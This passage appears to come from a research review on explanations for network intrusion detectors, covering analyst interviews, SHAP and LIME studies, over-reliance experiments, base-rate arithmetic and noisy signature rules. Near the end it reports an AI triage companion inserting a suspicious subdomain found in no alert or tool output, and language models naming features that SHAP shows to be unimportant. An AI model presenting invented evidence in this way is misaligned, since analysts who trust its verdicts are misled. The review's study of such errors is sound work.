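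Participants cared more about false alarms than about missed attacks. They would drop a tool that raised too many false alarms, but they were more tolerant of missed attacks because every tool misses some and another tool might catch them. This preference partly reflects what analysts notice at work, since they have to deal with each false alarm but may never learn of a missed attack.

### Checking the model and understanding the event

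Mink and colleagues then described four kinds of explanation and asked whether each would help. Nearly everyone was positive, but few reported seeing them in a security tool.

| Explanation | Expected it to help | Had encountered it |
|---|---|---|
| Highlighted features | 15 of 18 | 3 |
| The model's confidence | 14 of 18 | 7 |
| Similar past examples | 16 of 18 | 3 |
| Relevant history of the file, address or flow | 16 of 18 | 4 |

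So most of the 15 people who liked highlighted features were predicting how they would react to something new. The example was also easy to understand because it gave a reason in terms analysts already use, that a file was malicious because it sent requests to servers known to control malware. Someone who finds that helpful may not be helped by a flow statistic and its weight.

Ten participants wanted explanations so they could check whether the model was working correctly. For example, a security expert might see that the model relied on the wrong features and tell its developers. Nine wanted explanations to help them understand the event, such as what the attacker was doing and whether it had happened before.

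Highlighted features could both help explain an event and serve as a check on the model, but nobody mentioned using the model's confidence to understand an event. Opinions also differed on how useful confidence was as a check. One manager suggested investigating by hand anything below 70% certainty. A researcher said that a figure like 72% made security people nervous because they want a definite answer.

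An analyst checking the model needs an explanation that is faithful to how it reached its decision, but an analyst trying to understand the event can use any true and relevant information, whether or not the model had it. The account of the SSH login that Rastogi and colleagues prefer mainly helps the analyst understand the event. If a display mixes the two kinds of explanation, the analyst may think the detector used a threat report that was added after the alert.

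Some participants worried about wrong explanations. An engineer described how a wrong explanation could persuade an analyst to dismiss a real attack as a false alarm. An analyst wanted tools to warn users that the machine could be wrong and to show any inconsistencies in its evidence. Advice on how to respond seemed even riskier. One manager wanted to know at once which addresses and ports to block, but recognised that a wrong instruction could do more damage than a wrong general explanation. Another pointed out that the organisation had approved procedures for responding to attacks, which a tool's suggestions might contradict.

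All 18 interviews took place before ChatGPT was released in November 2022, and no participant was judging an explanation from a language model. Fluent explanations from these models make the fear of convincing mistakes more relevant now.

### SHAP and LIME beside a Suricata alert

The closest direct comparison is Eriksson and Grov's *Towards XAI in the SOC*. In 2022 they showed ten people an alert from a signature and a similar one from a learned detector. All ten worked for the same organisation, either in its security operations centre or supporting it. Most had a master's degree, and most were used to signatures.

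The attack used the tool nmap to run a SYN scan, which sends SYN packets to many ports to find out which ones respond. The signature was a Suricata rule that raised an alert when one source sent 50 SYN packets in a second. Participants saw both the alert and the rule.

The learned detector was a neural network trained on the reconnaissance records in UNSW-NB15. Participants saw its alert with no explanation, with a LIME explanation and with a SHAP one. Each explanation included a table of the three highest-scoring features, a summary of the training data and a written account of how the features might matter. The SHAP table contained these values.

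| Feature | Value | SHAP score |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol | ipv6-no ("no next header" in IPv6) | 0.18 |
| Time to live from the source | 254 | 0.14 |
| TCP window from the source | 0 | 0.09 |

Participants found the signature's alert detailed and easy to understand, though the rule was strict in what it could detect. They thought the learned detector gave a better overview of the data. One said that SHAP and LIME showed "values (features) I never would have thought of checking" and sped up the work by putting the most important features first. As a group, though, participants did not find either kind of alert faster to analyze.

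The analysts also said that the explanations did not give them enough to make a decision, and that it was unclear how they could influence the detector's future predictions. Interpreting the learned detector's alerts seemed to require more knowledge and analytical skill, partly because there were more features to consider.

Eriksson and Grov did not test comprehension, so nobody knows how many participants misread the scores. But the SHAP table has at least three problems, and the paper does not mention any participant noticing them.

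- The signature matches only TCP packets, while the protocol in the table is not TCP. The learned detector's alert therefore concerned a different kind of traffic, which weakens the comparison.
- A flow that does not use TCP has no TCP window. The zero may be a placeholder for a missing value, in which case the third feature mostly repeats the first.
- A time to live of 254 is what a sensor would record one router away from a device that starts at 255. It may identify equipment in the test network and not the scan. Corea and colleagues' models often relied on the same feature in this dataset.

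An analyst who started with the highest scores, as the participant quoted above planned to, might therefore start with a shortcut. A novel feature may reflect insight or a fault in the data, and an interview about first impressions can't show which.

Eriksson and Grov expected analysts to want the model's workings hidden, but many wanted to understand the model better than SHAP and LIME allowed, including how it behaved as a whole. This seems to contradict Rastogi and colleagues, whose interviewees had little use for model internals during triage, but the situations were different. Someone deciding whether to rely on an unfamiliar detector has more reason to ask how it works than someone with a queue of alerts, who has to decide what to do about them. An organisation could explain how the detector works once, in training or documentation, rather than in each alert.

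For both signatures and learned detectors, participants wanted to know where the rule or model came from, how often its past alerts had been right, and where on the network the sensor was. None of this requires an importance score, and the past precision of a rule or model may be more useful at triage than a list of features.

### Which experts took part?

Some evaluations by "experts" don't involve anyone who handles alerts. In *Explainable AI for Intrusion Detection Systems*, Durojaye and Naiseh built a detector at Bournemouth University that used a random forest to select 15 features and XGBoost to classify the traffic, with more than 99% accuracy. They used LIME to explain its predictions.

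Nine people evaluated it. Three were academics, three were machine learning engineers with experience of Kaggle competitions, two answered questions on the programming site Stack Overflow, and one was a security engineer active on GitHub. Six said they trusted the model based on the explanations. Five thought they might use it to make decisions, three were unsure, and one would not use it. Only four thought the explanation of how the model worked was complete.

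These ratings do not show whether the six were right to trust it. In the paper's LIME example, the feature with the largest weight lowered the model's confidence in its prediction, so anyone who read the list as reasons for the prediction would have misunderstood the first entry. The evaluators did not have to interpret such a list correctly or find an error in it. The evaluation also covered the model's performance figures, and the 99% accuracy may have influenced their trust as much as LIME did.

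Six US Navy analysts assessed two learned tools for network security in a 2020 study by Oesch, Bridges and colleagues. They were suitable participants, but six is a small sample. Mink and colleagues list missing documentation and inconsistent interfaces among the problems. Eriksson and Grov report that the analysts did not understand how the tools produced their scores, which led to mistrust and misuse. One analyst lost trust in a tool that provided only a score. Better explanations might have helped that analyst, but they would not have fixed the inconsistent interfaces.

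*More Questions than Answers?* (Suh, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports a mixed response when developers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory added SHAP and LIME to a tool for software analysts. The tool used a neural network to decide whether a Python file contained machine learning code, and highlighted the words that influenced the decision. SHAP sometimes marked a word as strong support for the decision while LIME marked it as evidence against the decision, which confused users. Some users also expected the explanations to retrain the model and correct its mistakes.

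But one user asked whether the model should rely on words like `def` and `print`, which are common in all kinds of Python programs. A question like that can uncover a shortcut, and this one came from someone who knew the subject but not the mathematics of SHAP. These are informal impressions from demonstrations, and they concern source code rather than network traffic.

Researchers across the field struggle to recruit working analysts. Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026), in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, reviewed 55 studies with human participants and found only 14 that stated they had recruited exclusively from security operations centres. Mink and colleagues had most success recruiting through personal contacts and the freelance marketplace Upwork. Rastogi and colleagues asked respondents to pass their survey on, and acknowledge that this may have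 favoured people with many professional contacts. Analysts who volunteer to discuss explanations are probably more interested in them than their colleagues.

### What analysts did with TreeSHAP at work

A deployment can show whether analysts open explanations during their normal work, outside interviews. In *Explainable AI in Cybersecurity Operations*, Nyre-Yu, Morris and colleagues added TreeSHAP to the tools of an eleven-person team at a large company. The model flagged malicious files, such as PDFs, rather than network flows. For each file, the display listed the ten most influential features, with red bars for "malicious" and green bars for "benign".

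The researchers recorded clicks for 36 days before the change and 43 days after it. The classifier raised 2,834 alerts in that time, and analysts promoted 17 of them to events that needed further work. They opened the older explanation display in two of the nine events before the change and the new one in two of the eight events after it. The analysis covers only these 17 events, so it does not show how often analysts looked at explanations for the other alerts.

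Part of the reason was that the explanations were in an expandable menu in a second program, away from the screen where analysts recorded their decisions, and that some analysts had missed the training session. Nyre-Yu and colleagues also concluded that they had been wrong to assume understanding the model's reasons would help with triage. The analysts already trusted the classifier, had other sources of information, and could examine the suspicious file itself, so working out why one of several detection tools had flagged it was not an efficient use of their time.

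Only one of the eleven answered the questionnaire about trust and satisfaction. The researchers then interviewed three people who maintained the model, and this group was more interested. Their work included finding wrong predictions, deciding which new examples to add to the training data and proposing new features. They wanted the display to show the model's confidence, clear definitions of the features and the part of the file behind each value. In Mink and colleagues' terms, the maintainers needed to check the model, while the analysts needed to understand the event. The team had first given TreeSHAP to the analysts, but it was better suited to the maintainers.

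Analysts can also misjudge what they need. Moosmann and colleagues gave twelve analysts real alerts from their own centre, and several complained afterwards that information had been missing. Nearly everything they named, such as the owner of an address or the role of a machine, was in the logs or the organisation's equipment database, but they had not found it in the half hour available. Analysts who ask for more context may therefore need a better way to search, and another panel of feature scores would give them more to search through.

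## Do explanations help people judge alerts correctly?

Interviews and ratings cannot show whether explanations help people judge alerts correctly. In 2022, Eriksson and Grov noted a lack of studies on how much explanations help analysts. A few experiments have appeared since, but most varied something other than the importance scores.

### What a fair test needs

In the basic experiment, analysts judge a set of alerts, some with an explanation and some without, and researchers count the correct decisions. Judging an alert once affects how an analyst judges it again, so each alert should appear with its explanation for some analysts and without it for others. Otherwise a difference in accuracy could arise because one set of alerts was easier, not because the explanations helped.

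The set must also include alerts the detector gets wrong, counted separately. In an invented example, a detector flags 100 connections as attacks, and 90 of them are attacks.

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Real attacks that analysts accept as real | 74 of 90 | 90 of 90 |
| False alarms that analysts reject | 6 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Correct decisions | 80 | 90 |

Accuracy rises by ten percentage points, but only because people agreed with the detector more often after seeing the explanation, and most of the test alerts were real. Accepting a system's output when it is wrong is called over-reliance. If only 5 in 100 alerts were real, the same analysts would make about 61 correct decisions per 100 alerts without the explanation and 5 with it.

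Studies of this question should recruit people who triage alerts for a living, because they have knowledge and habits that students lack. Speed and confidence are worth recording, but only alongside accuracy, because an explanation does harm if it leads people to make the same mistakes faster and with more confidence. Simulated analysts are a poor substitute for real ones because researchers have to assume how they would react to an explanation, and that reaction is what the study should measure. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) relied mainly on simulated analysts and acknowledges that simulation cannot adequately reflect how analysts think at work.

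### ContextBuddy and the choice of features

*ContextBuddy* (Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025) tested an assistant that chose which groups of flow features, such as packet counts or timing, to show for each alert. The assistant had learned these choices from simulated analysts, which were programs that requested groups of features one at a time and earned rewards for correct, confident classifications.

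Twelve of the 13 participants had never used an intrusion detection system. Each participant sorted 12 alerts from the HIKARI-2021 dataset into six classes, four for attacks and two for harmless traffic ("benign" and "background"). They saw four alerts with all the features, four with only the features ContextBuddy chose ("one-time" assistance), and four with a panel for switching between the two views ("iterative" assistance). Each set of four had two alerts that a classifier had got right with high confidence, one false alarm and one missed attack. The classifier was therefore wrong on half of the alerts, which is a strength of the design.

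| | All features | One-time | Iterative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 65.4% | 86.5% | 65.4% |
| Correct on the false alarm | 0 of 13 | 7 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| Time per alert | 187 s | 142 s | 183 s |
| Confidence | 79.9% | 84.6% | 79.6% |
| Trust in the explanations (out of 7) | 5.23 | 4.95 | 4.94 |

Accuracy improved by 21.1 percentage points (the abstract gives this as 21.1%), or about a third more correct answers. Participants were also 24% faster.

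SHAP values were apparently on the screen in all three conditions. Singh and colleagues report how much participants trusted and used the explanations in the all-features condition too, and the only display element they describe as exclusive to one condition is the panel for choosing features. The experiment therefore compared more features with fewer, rather than SHAP with no SHAP, so the gain is not evidence that importance scores help.

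The scores may also have changed. ContextBuddy calculates SHAP values using a separate classifier for each combination of feature groups, so people who saw fewer features probably saw an explanation of a different model. Participants said afterwards that the two views could point to different answers on the harder alerts.

One-time assistance produced 11 more correct answers than the full display, but 7 of those were on just two false alarms, one in each set of four alerts. In both, the classifier had mistaken background traffic for password guessing, and in one case the two classes were almost tied. A participant who answered "benign" would have been marked wrong despite recognising that the traffic was harmless, so the score doesn't quite measure the decision an analyst makes at triage.

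Participants may have just followed the evidence on the screen. On its own, ContextBuddy got one of the study's three false alarms right. If that alarm was one of the two used here, about half the participants would have seen it with one-time assistance, and following the evidence would have led to roughly seven correct answers out of 13. This is a guess, because the published results don't give the answers for each alert.

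The poor result for iterative assistance is hard to interpret as well. Participants always used it last, when they may have been tired, and always on the same four alerts. The false alarm among those four was also harder to judge. The classifier gave the wrong class a probability of 56% and the right one 13%, compared with 39% and 38% for one of the false alarms in the other sets.

Participants' confidence hardly tracked their accuracy. When shown all the features, they were about 80% sure of their answers but right 65% of the time. Confidence differed by five points between the full display and one-time assistance, so a study that measured only confidence would have missed most of the effect on accuracy.

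### Four styles of explanation

Rajhans (2025), in *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, compared four ways of presenting an AI system's recommendation about an alert. The participants were 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students with a background in security. Each judged 16 alerts, four in each style, as a real threat, a benign anomaly or a false positive. Software generated the benign events, and the other alerts came from a company's threat intelligence. Two senior analysts checked the answer key.

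One explanation style showed the system's confidence as a bar. Another gave two or three sentences of reasoning. A third gave a counterfactual, for example that the alert would drop in priority if the source address were not on a list of known threats. This style sometimes included sliders for trying other values. The hybrid style showed the confidence bar and revealed the written reasoning on request.

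| | Confidence | Text | Counterfactual | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 65% | 71% | 78% | 82% |
| Time per alert | 18.4 s | 16.7 s | 21.2 s | 19.1 s |
| Workload (0–100) | 37.5 | 42.1 | 58.3 | 49.6 |
| Trust (0–100) | 54.2 | 62.7 | 71.4 | 77.9 |
| First decision changed | 12% | 18% | 19% | 23% |

Accuracy was clearly higher with the hybrid and counterfactual styles than with the other two, but the difference between hybrid and counterfactual was too small to be statistically significant. Counterfactuals took the most effort. Each style was tested on only 96 decisions, so the difference between 65% and 82% accuracy is about 17 decisions. Rajhans presents the design advice drawn from these results as preliminary.

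Nobody judged alerts without an explanation, so the comparison shows only that some styles of explanation did better than others, not that explanations help. None of the styles used importance scores. The example counterfactual is also easier to use than most that a flow-based detector could produce, because an analyst already knows what a threat list is and can look up the address.

The trust figures come from a questionnaire about trust in automation. Rajhans calls them "trust calibration", but that term normally means that people trust the system more when it is right and less when it is wrong, and the paper does not report how often the system's recommendations were wrong. The most accurate explanation style may have helped people catch mistakes, or it may have persuaded them to follow advice that was mostly good, as in the invented example. The share of changed decisions doesn't show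 which happened, because the study counted changes in either direction after people read the explanation.

Rajhans observed over-reliance among the less experienced participants, who read the written reasoning quickly and sometimes accepted it without question. Several practitioners were wary of it. The accuracy figures combine the two groups, so we can't tell how much over-reliance lowered the less experienced group's accuracy.

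### Would people notice a wrong explanation?

Readers preferred prose to plots in a 2026 Brazilian study, *Can LLMs Explain AI?*. Freitas, Rodrigues and colleagues showed 38 people three explanations of a random forest that classified network traffic using six features. One explanation consisted of SHAP and LIME plots. The language models GPT-5 and GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller model that can run on an organisation's own machines, each wrote another from the same scores. When asked which explanation was most useful, 22 people chose GPT-5's text, 13 chose GPT-OSS-20B's and 3 chose the plots.

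Only six of the 38 participants rated their knowledge of cybersecurity as advanced, and none had to judge an alert, so the result shows only which explanations they preferred. Their opinions of the plots also depended on the audience they had in mind. Twenty-one considered the plots suitable for a technical audience, compared with 19 for GPT-5's text, though GPT-OSS-20B's text did slightly better than both.

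In the same study, Freitas and colleagues first asked the language models to explain the random forest without the SHAP and LIME results. Both models named the user agent, the text with which a client identifies its software, as one of the most important features, although its SHAP importance was close to zero. On average, two of GPT-5's top three features and one of GPT-OSS-20B's were among those that SHAP or LIME ranked highest. The language models appear to have judged some features by what their names suggest.

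Freitas and colleagues left these explanations out of the survey because they were unreliable. If participants had seen them alongside the explanations written from real scores, the survey could have shown whether people can tell the two apart. Of the 38 participants, 37 endorsed GPT-5's text, but we don't know how many would have endorsed an invented explanation.

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) studied an AI companion that drafts verdicts on alerts in a working security operations centre. On seven tickets, the draft verdict was malicious but the analyst closed the ticket as benign. The companion made a clear error on only one of them. In that case, a Windows machine had contacted a harmless website that reports a visitor's public IP address, and a signature had fired because some password-stealing malware does the same. The signature's reference linked to a page about one such program.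 The companion looked up that program's digital fingerprint as though it had come from the machine, although nothing connected the program to the machine.

The study also found that one of the companion's drafts included a suspicious subdomain that was in neither the alert nor the output of any tool the companion had used. Since an analyst caught one of the companion's mistakes, the study concludes that the analysts did not trust it blindly.

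That conclusion is reasonable for the case in question, but disagreements don't reveal over-reliance. When an analyst accepts the companion's wrong draft, the two verdicts match and the ticket looks like a success. To find such cases, someone would have to investigate a sample of the tickets on which the analyst and the companion agreed, without seeing either verdict.

### How well do analysts explain their own decisions?

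People who want a detector to explain its alerts usually assume that a good analyst could explain them. Moosmann and colleagues tested this with the twelve analysts mentioned in the previous section, whose centre had no AI assistance at the time. Each had 30 minutes to decide whether six sets of alerts were true or false alarms and to write down why. The centre's ordinary detection rules had produced the alerts some weeks earlier.

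| Cause of the alert | Type | Correct verdicts (of 12) | Correct reasons (of 12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled scan by an internal security tool | False | 12 | 8 |
| Developers' traffic that the firewall allows | False | 11 | 1 |
| Machine contacting an attacker's server | True | 9 | 5 |
| Windows checking its internet connection | False | 9 | 2 |
| Repeated packets from an unstable Wi-Fi link | False | 9 | 3 |
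| Malicious PowerShell script | True | 10 | 4 |

The analysts got 60 of the 72 verdicts right, or 83%. Calling every alert false would have scored 67%. Reported percentages for correct reasons vary because they use different denominators. The paper's summary lists 22 correct reasons, which is 31% of all decisions, 37% of the correct verdicts, and 39% of the 57 correct verdicts for which the analyst gave a reason, the figure in the abstract. The individual analysts' results in the table above add up to 23, but the difference is too small to matter much.

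A more serious uncertainty is whether the Windows connection check was a false alarm. The paper classes it as a trivial false alarm, but a footnote calls the alarm true and says that the machine should never have sent this traffic. If the footnote is right, the analysts' accuracy falls to 75%. Apparently, even people with weeks to study an alert and full access to the company's records can struggle to agree on what it was.

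Three reviewers judged the analysts' written reasons and initially agreed on 82% of them. A reason counted if it showed that the analyst understood the cause or gave information a colleague could use. Repeating the alert's name ("Suspected Botnet") or noting that another tool had blocked the file did not count. The scan was easiest to explain because the organisation's equipment database identified the scanner. Participants found it easy to dismiss the developers' traffic but hard to explain why, and some said it had just looked normal.

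Neither experience nor confidence predicted good reasons. Someone with more than ten years in IT gave one of the weakest sets of reasons. One of the three lowest scorers finished in 18 minutes and expressed high confidence without having looked at the alerts' detailed fields.

The analysts had about five minutes for each case, and Moosmann and colleagues accept that some may have understood an alert but described it badly. In an earlier exercise they cite, four analysts classified 36 of 40 alerts correctly and took a median of ten minutes per alert, though having to think aloud slowed them down.

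### Should a detector have to meet a standard that people miss?

Of the analysts' 60 correct verdicts, 38 lacked a correct reason, so the centre would have to discard those 38 if it required a correct reason for every verdict. This is a fair objection to refusing to use a learned detector solely because it cannot explain each alert.

People also misjudge alerts. *SIR-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that investigate security incidents, cites operational data suggesting that Tier 2 analysts under time pressure typically recognise 85–90% of real attacks and dismiss 70–80% of false alarms. The agent in that study recognised 97.1% of attacks and dismissed 73.4% of false alarms. This comparison is rough because the analysts and the agent worked on different incidents. The agent dismissed only 61% of false alarms for password guessing and similar attacks.

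The analysts' test differed from the faithfulness tests earlier in this report. The reviewers compared each written reason with what had happened on the network. They did not check whether the analyst had acted on that reason; the analyst might instead have acted on a sense of familiarity that is hard to put into words. A SHAP plot could be perfectly faithful and still fail the reviewers' test, because a colleague learns no more from "number of hits" and "firewall action" than from "Suspected Botnet".

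There are also good reasons to be stricter with a detector than with an analyst. An analyst with a mistaken idea about Wi-Fi traffic will misjudge some alerts, but colleagues with other ideas will handle the rest. A detector that has learned a shortcut makes the same mistake on every connection that fits the shortcut. Colleagues can also ask the analyst a follow-up question or have them recheck the server's login records.

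The consistent approach is to judge human and machine verdicts by how often they are right on alerts from the same network, and to require reasons when someone else has to act on them. Moosmann and colleagues mention shift handovers, incident reports and audits. An unexplained verdict is inadequate for these, whether it came from a person or a machine.

### Two striking figures

Bouke and colleagues write in a review of earlier research that rule-based explanations raised the rate at which analysts validated alerts from 61% to 94%. They credit this finding to a 2021 paper by Mahbooba, Timilsina and colleagues, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) to Enhance Trust Management in Intrusion Detection Systems*. If correct, this would be one of the largest effects in the field and would favour readable rules.

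In that paper, Mahbooba and colleagues trained a decision tree on KDD, the 1999 predecessor of NSL-KDD. They examined which features matter, which rules the tree contains, and how its accuracy compares with that of other algorithms. No analysts validated alerts in their experiments, with or without an explanation. They argue that people can read such rules easily and that this should increase trust, but they did not test either claim with people. The 61% and 94% may come from another study, with this paper cited by mistake. Without that study, these figures are not evidence that rules or any other explanations help.

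*An Explainable AI-Based Alert Triage Framework for Security Operations Centres* (Poinkar and Kazi, 2026) describes an experiment that had almost the right design. In it, 24 professional analysts from three organisations judged alerts with the detector's label alone, with a SHAP explanation added, and with both a SHAP explanation and a counterfactual added. Each condition had 30 alerts, divided equally among real attacks, false alarms and borderline cases. Average triage time fell from 47.3 seconds with the label alone to 15.4 with SHAP and 8.2 with the counterfactual as well.

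Poinkar and Kazi report that both kinds of explanation significantly improved accuracy over the label alone, and that adding the counterfactual improved it by a further 7.3%. They do not give the accuracy for any of the three conditions, so readers can't tell how much SHAP helped, which the experiment could have shown. They don't report results for false alarms separately, which would show whether analysts had become better at catching the detector's mistakes or merely quicker to agree with it. They also don't say whether the order of the conditions varied between participants, so practice could account for part of the improvement.

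Analysts apparently took 47 seconds with only a label, but 8 seconds when they also had a chart and a counterfactual, a sentence about what would change the verdict. Poinkar and Kazi call this counterintuitive and suggest that counterfactuals help people decide on ambiguous alerts. Analysts may instead have looked for evidence when they had only a label and stopped looking when they had an explanation.

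Other details also make the paper hard to rely on. It compares its reduction in false alarms with a 28% reduction by "Veerasamy et al.", but cites an article by other people about how companies adopt generative AI. It also estimates that about 600 fewer false alarms a day would save analysts around 30 hours, or three minutes per alarm, although the slowest condition in its own experiment took 47 seconds per alarm.

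The only direct evidence on importance scores comes from one experiment, which does not report accuracy figures. ContextBuddy showed SHAP values throughout, Rajhans did not test them, and the Brazilian study asked people only which explanation they preferred. A list of scores may well help analysts judge alerts, but none of these studies measured how much it helps or how often it leads analysts to accept a false alert.

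## Which is more reliable in daily use, a signature or a learned detector?

Suppose a network carries 1,000,000 flows a day and 100 of them are attacks. A learned detector catches 99% of the attacks and wrongly flags 0.1% of the benign flows, which would be a good result in a laboratory test. Every day it raises 99 true alerts and about 1,000 false ones, so its precision, the share of alerts that are real attacks, is about 9%.

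The general formula is

precision = π·d / (π·d + (1 − π)·f),

where π is the share of flows that are attacks, d the share of attacks that the detector catches, and f the share of benign flows that it wrongly flags. Benign flows outnumber attacks by almost 10,000 to 1 here, so f matters far more than d. Catching every attack would raise precision only from 9.0% to 9.1%.

| False positive rate | False alerts a day | Precision |
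|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 1% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 50% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 91% |

In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson considered a small site with a million log records and two intrusions a day, each intrusion touching ten records. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. Axelsson expected people to stop believing a detector well before half its alarms were false. He based this on studies of operators in places like power stations and paper mills, because nobody had run such experiments on security staff.

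Axelsson then compared published results with this target. The statistical anomaly detectors, which flag unusual behaviour, raised at least ten times too many false alarms. The best signature-based system in a US military evaluation came close to the target. Two learned detectors, including RIPPER, also came close, but they were tested on records of programs' requests to the operating system rather than on network traffic. Axelsson left open how well the signature-based system would perform in the field.

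The same arithmetic applies to signatures. A sensor runs tens of thousands of them, so false alerts add up even if each signature almost never matches harmless traffic. If each of 50,000 signatures wrongly matched one flow in a billion, a network with a million flows a day would get 50 false alerts daily. Ndichu and colleagues cite a measurement from one large operations centre, where only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to true attacks.

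### Why learning might suit this task badly

False alarms were one of several reasons that Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson, the original developer of Zeek, gave in *Outside the Closed World* (2010) for why operators used so few of the many learned detectors researchers had published. They argued that intrusion detection differs from the tasks where machine learning had done well. A shop that recommends the wrong book loses little, but a false alert wastes an analyst's time and a missed attack can do far more harm. Learning algorithms are good at recognising things that resemble their training examples, but people wanted them to find attacks unlike any seen before. Traffic varies so much, even within one organisation, that unusual traffic is common and mostly harmless. When a detector flags unusual traffic, the analyst still has to work out what the alert means. Researchers also had little realistic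 data to test on.

Sommer and Paxson were writing mainly about anomaly detectors. A tree ensemble trained on labelled attacks avoids one of their objections, because it detects activity similar to its training examples. But it may miss new kinds of attack, as the tests on unfamiliar attack families showed. Public datasets are no longer scarce, but many have serious faults, and the variety of real traffic is still a problem for any model moved to another network.

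The amount of work false alarms create for analysts has probably changed most since 2010, because AI agents can now check alerts first. The agent in *SIR-Bench* recognised 97.1% of attacks and dismissed 73.4% of false alarms. At those rates, an agent checking the 1,099 alerts above would pass on 96 true alerts and 266 false ones, raising precision from 9% to 27%, but would wrongly dismiss three attacks. This is a rough estimate, since the benchmark used other kinds of incident, but it suggests that automated triage makes a noisy detector easier to work with, even though most of the alerts reaching analysts would still be false.

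Sommer and Paxson wanted researchers to continue with machine learning, but recommended that they choose narrow tasks and seriously try to understand why a detector works. They also thought learning could help people find useful features, which they might then use to build a simpler detector that doesn't use machine learning. Importance scores could help identify those features even if the model were never deployed.

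### Faulty alerts and unwelcome ones

Signatures also produce many false alerts. For *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21 people from seven security operations centres. Fourteen of the 20 survey respondents agreed that their tools frequently raised false alerts, and two disagreed. Only two of the 20 reported using tools based on machine learning, so most of these complaints must concern signatures and other written rules.

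The interviewees distinguished false alarms, which have no security event behind them, from what one of them called benign triggers. In a benign trigger, the rule correctly matches what it was written to detect, but the organisation has a legitimate reason for it. One manager gave the example of Snort signatures that correctly identify outdated versions of Java but produce many alerts because a lot of companies have a lot of old Java. The same manager had a customer that sold drop tables, apparently a kind of folding side table. Its sales kept triggering a signature for SQL injection, an attack that slips database commands into a web request, because "drop table" is also a database command.

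The 99% in the title of Alahmadi and colleagues' paper comes from a lead analyst's description of the alarms at one centre. They conclude that these were mostly benign triggers, but the evidence is weak, because the person who said that most alarms were benign triggers worked at a different centre and the study did not count benign triggers at either. *Ruling the Unruly* (Teuwen, Mulders and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research suggesting that almost half of all alerts were benign triggers and about a quarter were failed attacks.

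The two problems need different repairs. The drop-table signature needs a better condition, while the Java signatures need a list of machines that are allowed to run old versions, which only the organisation can supply. Learned detectors have the same two problems. If a backup program really does open 40 connections a minute, a model trained elsewhere may flag it every night. Better training data from other networks won't fix this, because it can't show that this organisation permits the program.

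### A few rules make most of the noise

Vermeer, van Eeten and Gañán (2022), in *Ruling the Rules*, analysed nine years of alerts from a company that monitored hundreds of networks. The company's 130,000 rules raised 62 million alerts. 85% of the rules never raised one, and 672 rules, about 0.5%, raised 80% of the alerts. Analysts considered 1.2% of the alerts worth investigating and grouped them into about 150,000 incidents. Around 9% of the incidents carried real risk, and 106 were successful break-ins.

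The noisiest rules were seldom useful. Only 89 of those 672 contributed to an investigation. The company's own rules did much better than the ones it bought. They made up 3% of the collection but appeared in 27% of the incidents that turned out to be real. Their average precision was 0.74, compared with 0.68 and 0.65 for the rules from the two commercial suppliers.

Those figures overstate the precision of all three, because they cover only incidents that analysts had already picked out as suspicious and count incidents labelled "not interesting" as true. The study's totals are also inconsistent. It reports that 16% of incidents were false positives, but lists only 69,471 of 150,437 (46%) as true.

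Teuwen and colleagues studied two customers of another monitoring company, a large educational institution and a medium-sized IT firm. Over 390 days, the signatures raised about 30 million alerts and the company reported 42 incidents, about one for every 700,000 alerts. The company reported an incident only if at least one step of an attack had succeeded, so many of the other alerts may have been real attempts that failed. Yet about 80% of the rules that fired raised less than one alert a day.

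A few noisy signatures can give a whole collection very low precision, even if nearly all the others rarely raise alerts. This makes it slightly odd to compare signatures with a learned detector. A team can switch off the worst of thousands of signatures without changing the rest, but a tree ensemble is one large detector, and nobody can remove only the part that raises false alarms on the backup program.

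### How teams quieten their rules

For *Alert Alchemy*, Vermeer, Kadenko and colleagues (2023) interviewed 17 people who write or manage detection rules at nine organisations. All 17 judged a rule by how many alerts it raised, and 16 by how many of those alerts were false. Only three mentioned attacks that a rule had missed. Most of the organisations spend several weeks adjusting their rules to a new client's network. Two write a separate set of fewer than 100 rules for each client.

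Rules bought from a supplier are harder to adjust. A team can switch one off, but the supplier's next update will overwrite any edits the team makes to it. One supplier released a rule that raised an alert on any use of SMB1, an obsolete version of the Windows file-sharing protocol. Many companies still used SMB1 legitimately, and one interviewee said the rule "broke everything". Another interviewee complained that a collection the organisation paid for contained attackers' addresses that were three or four years out of date.

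Switching off a noisy rule also means missing any attacks it would have caught, so Teuwen and colleagues tried rewriting rules instead. One signature raised an alert whenever somebody requested the administration page of ColdFusion, a program for running websites. Most of its false alerts involved servers that did not run ColdFusion. The rewritten version records the request but raises an alert only if the server replies with status code 200, which means it delivered the page.

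They also compared rules that target similar attacks but differ in design. In one group, rules that matched the attack itself raised 78% fewer needless alerts than rules that matched something loosely associated with it. Among nine rules for a flaw in the logging software Log4j, limiting repeated alerts was associated with a 99% reduction in needless alerts. Nine rules are very few for such an estimate, but a reduction is unsurprising. In three groups, rules broadened to catch more variants of an attack raised more needless alerts.

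An analyst at the monitoring company then rewrote a set of noisy rules along these lines. Over 27 days in production, the new versions raised 167,245 fewer alerts than the old ones, a 98% reduction. Teuwen and colleagues ran both versions on CIC-IDS2017 to see whether the new rules still caught attacks.

| Traffic | Alerts from original rules | Alerts from rewritten rules |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | 2 | 0 |
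| SSH password guessing | 31 | 31 |
| Web password guessing, attempted only | 46 | 0 |
| Cross-site scripting | 320 | 3 |
| SQL injection | 17 | 3 |
| Port scan after infiltration | 105 | 8 |
| Port scan | 148 | 7 |

The rewritten rules deliberately ignore the attempted password guessing because it did not succeed, so they would not suit a team that wants early warning of attempts. The test also covers only a handful of staged attacks, so it can't rule out that the rewritten rules miss real ones.

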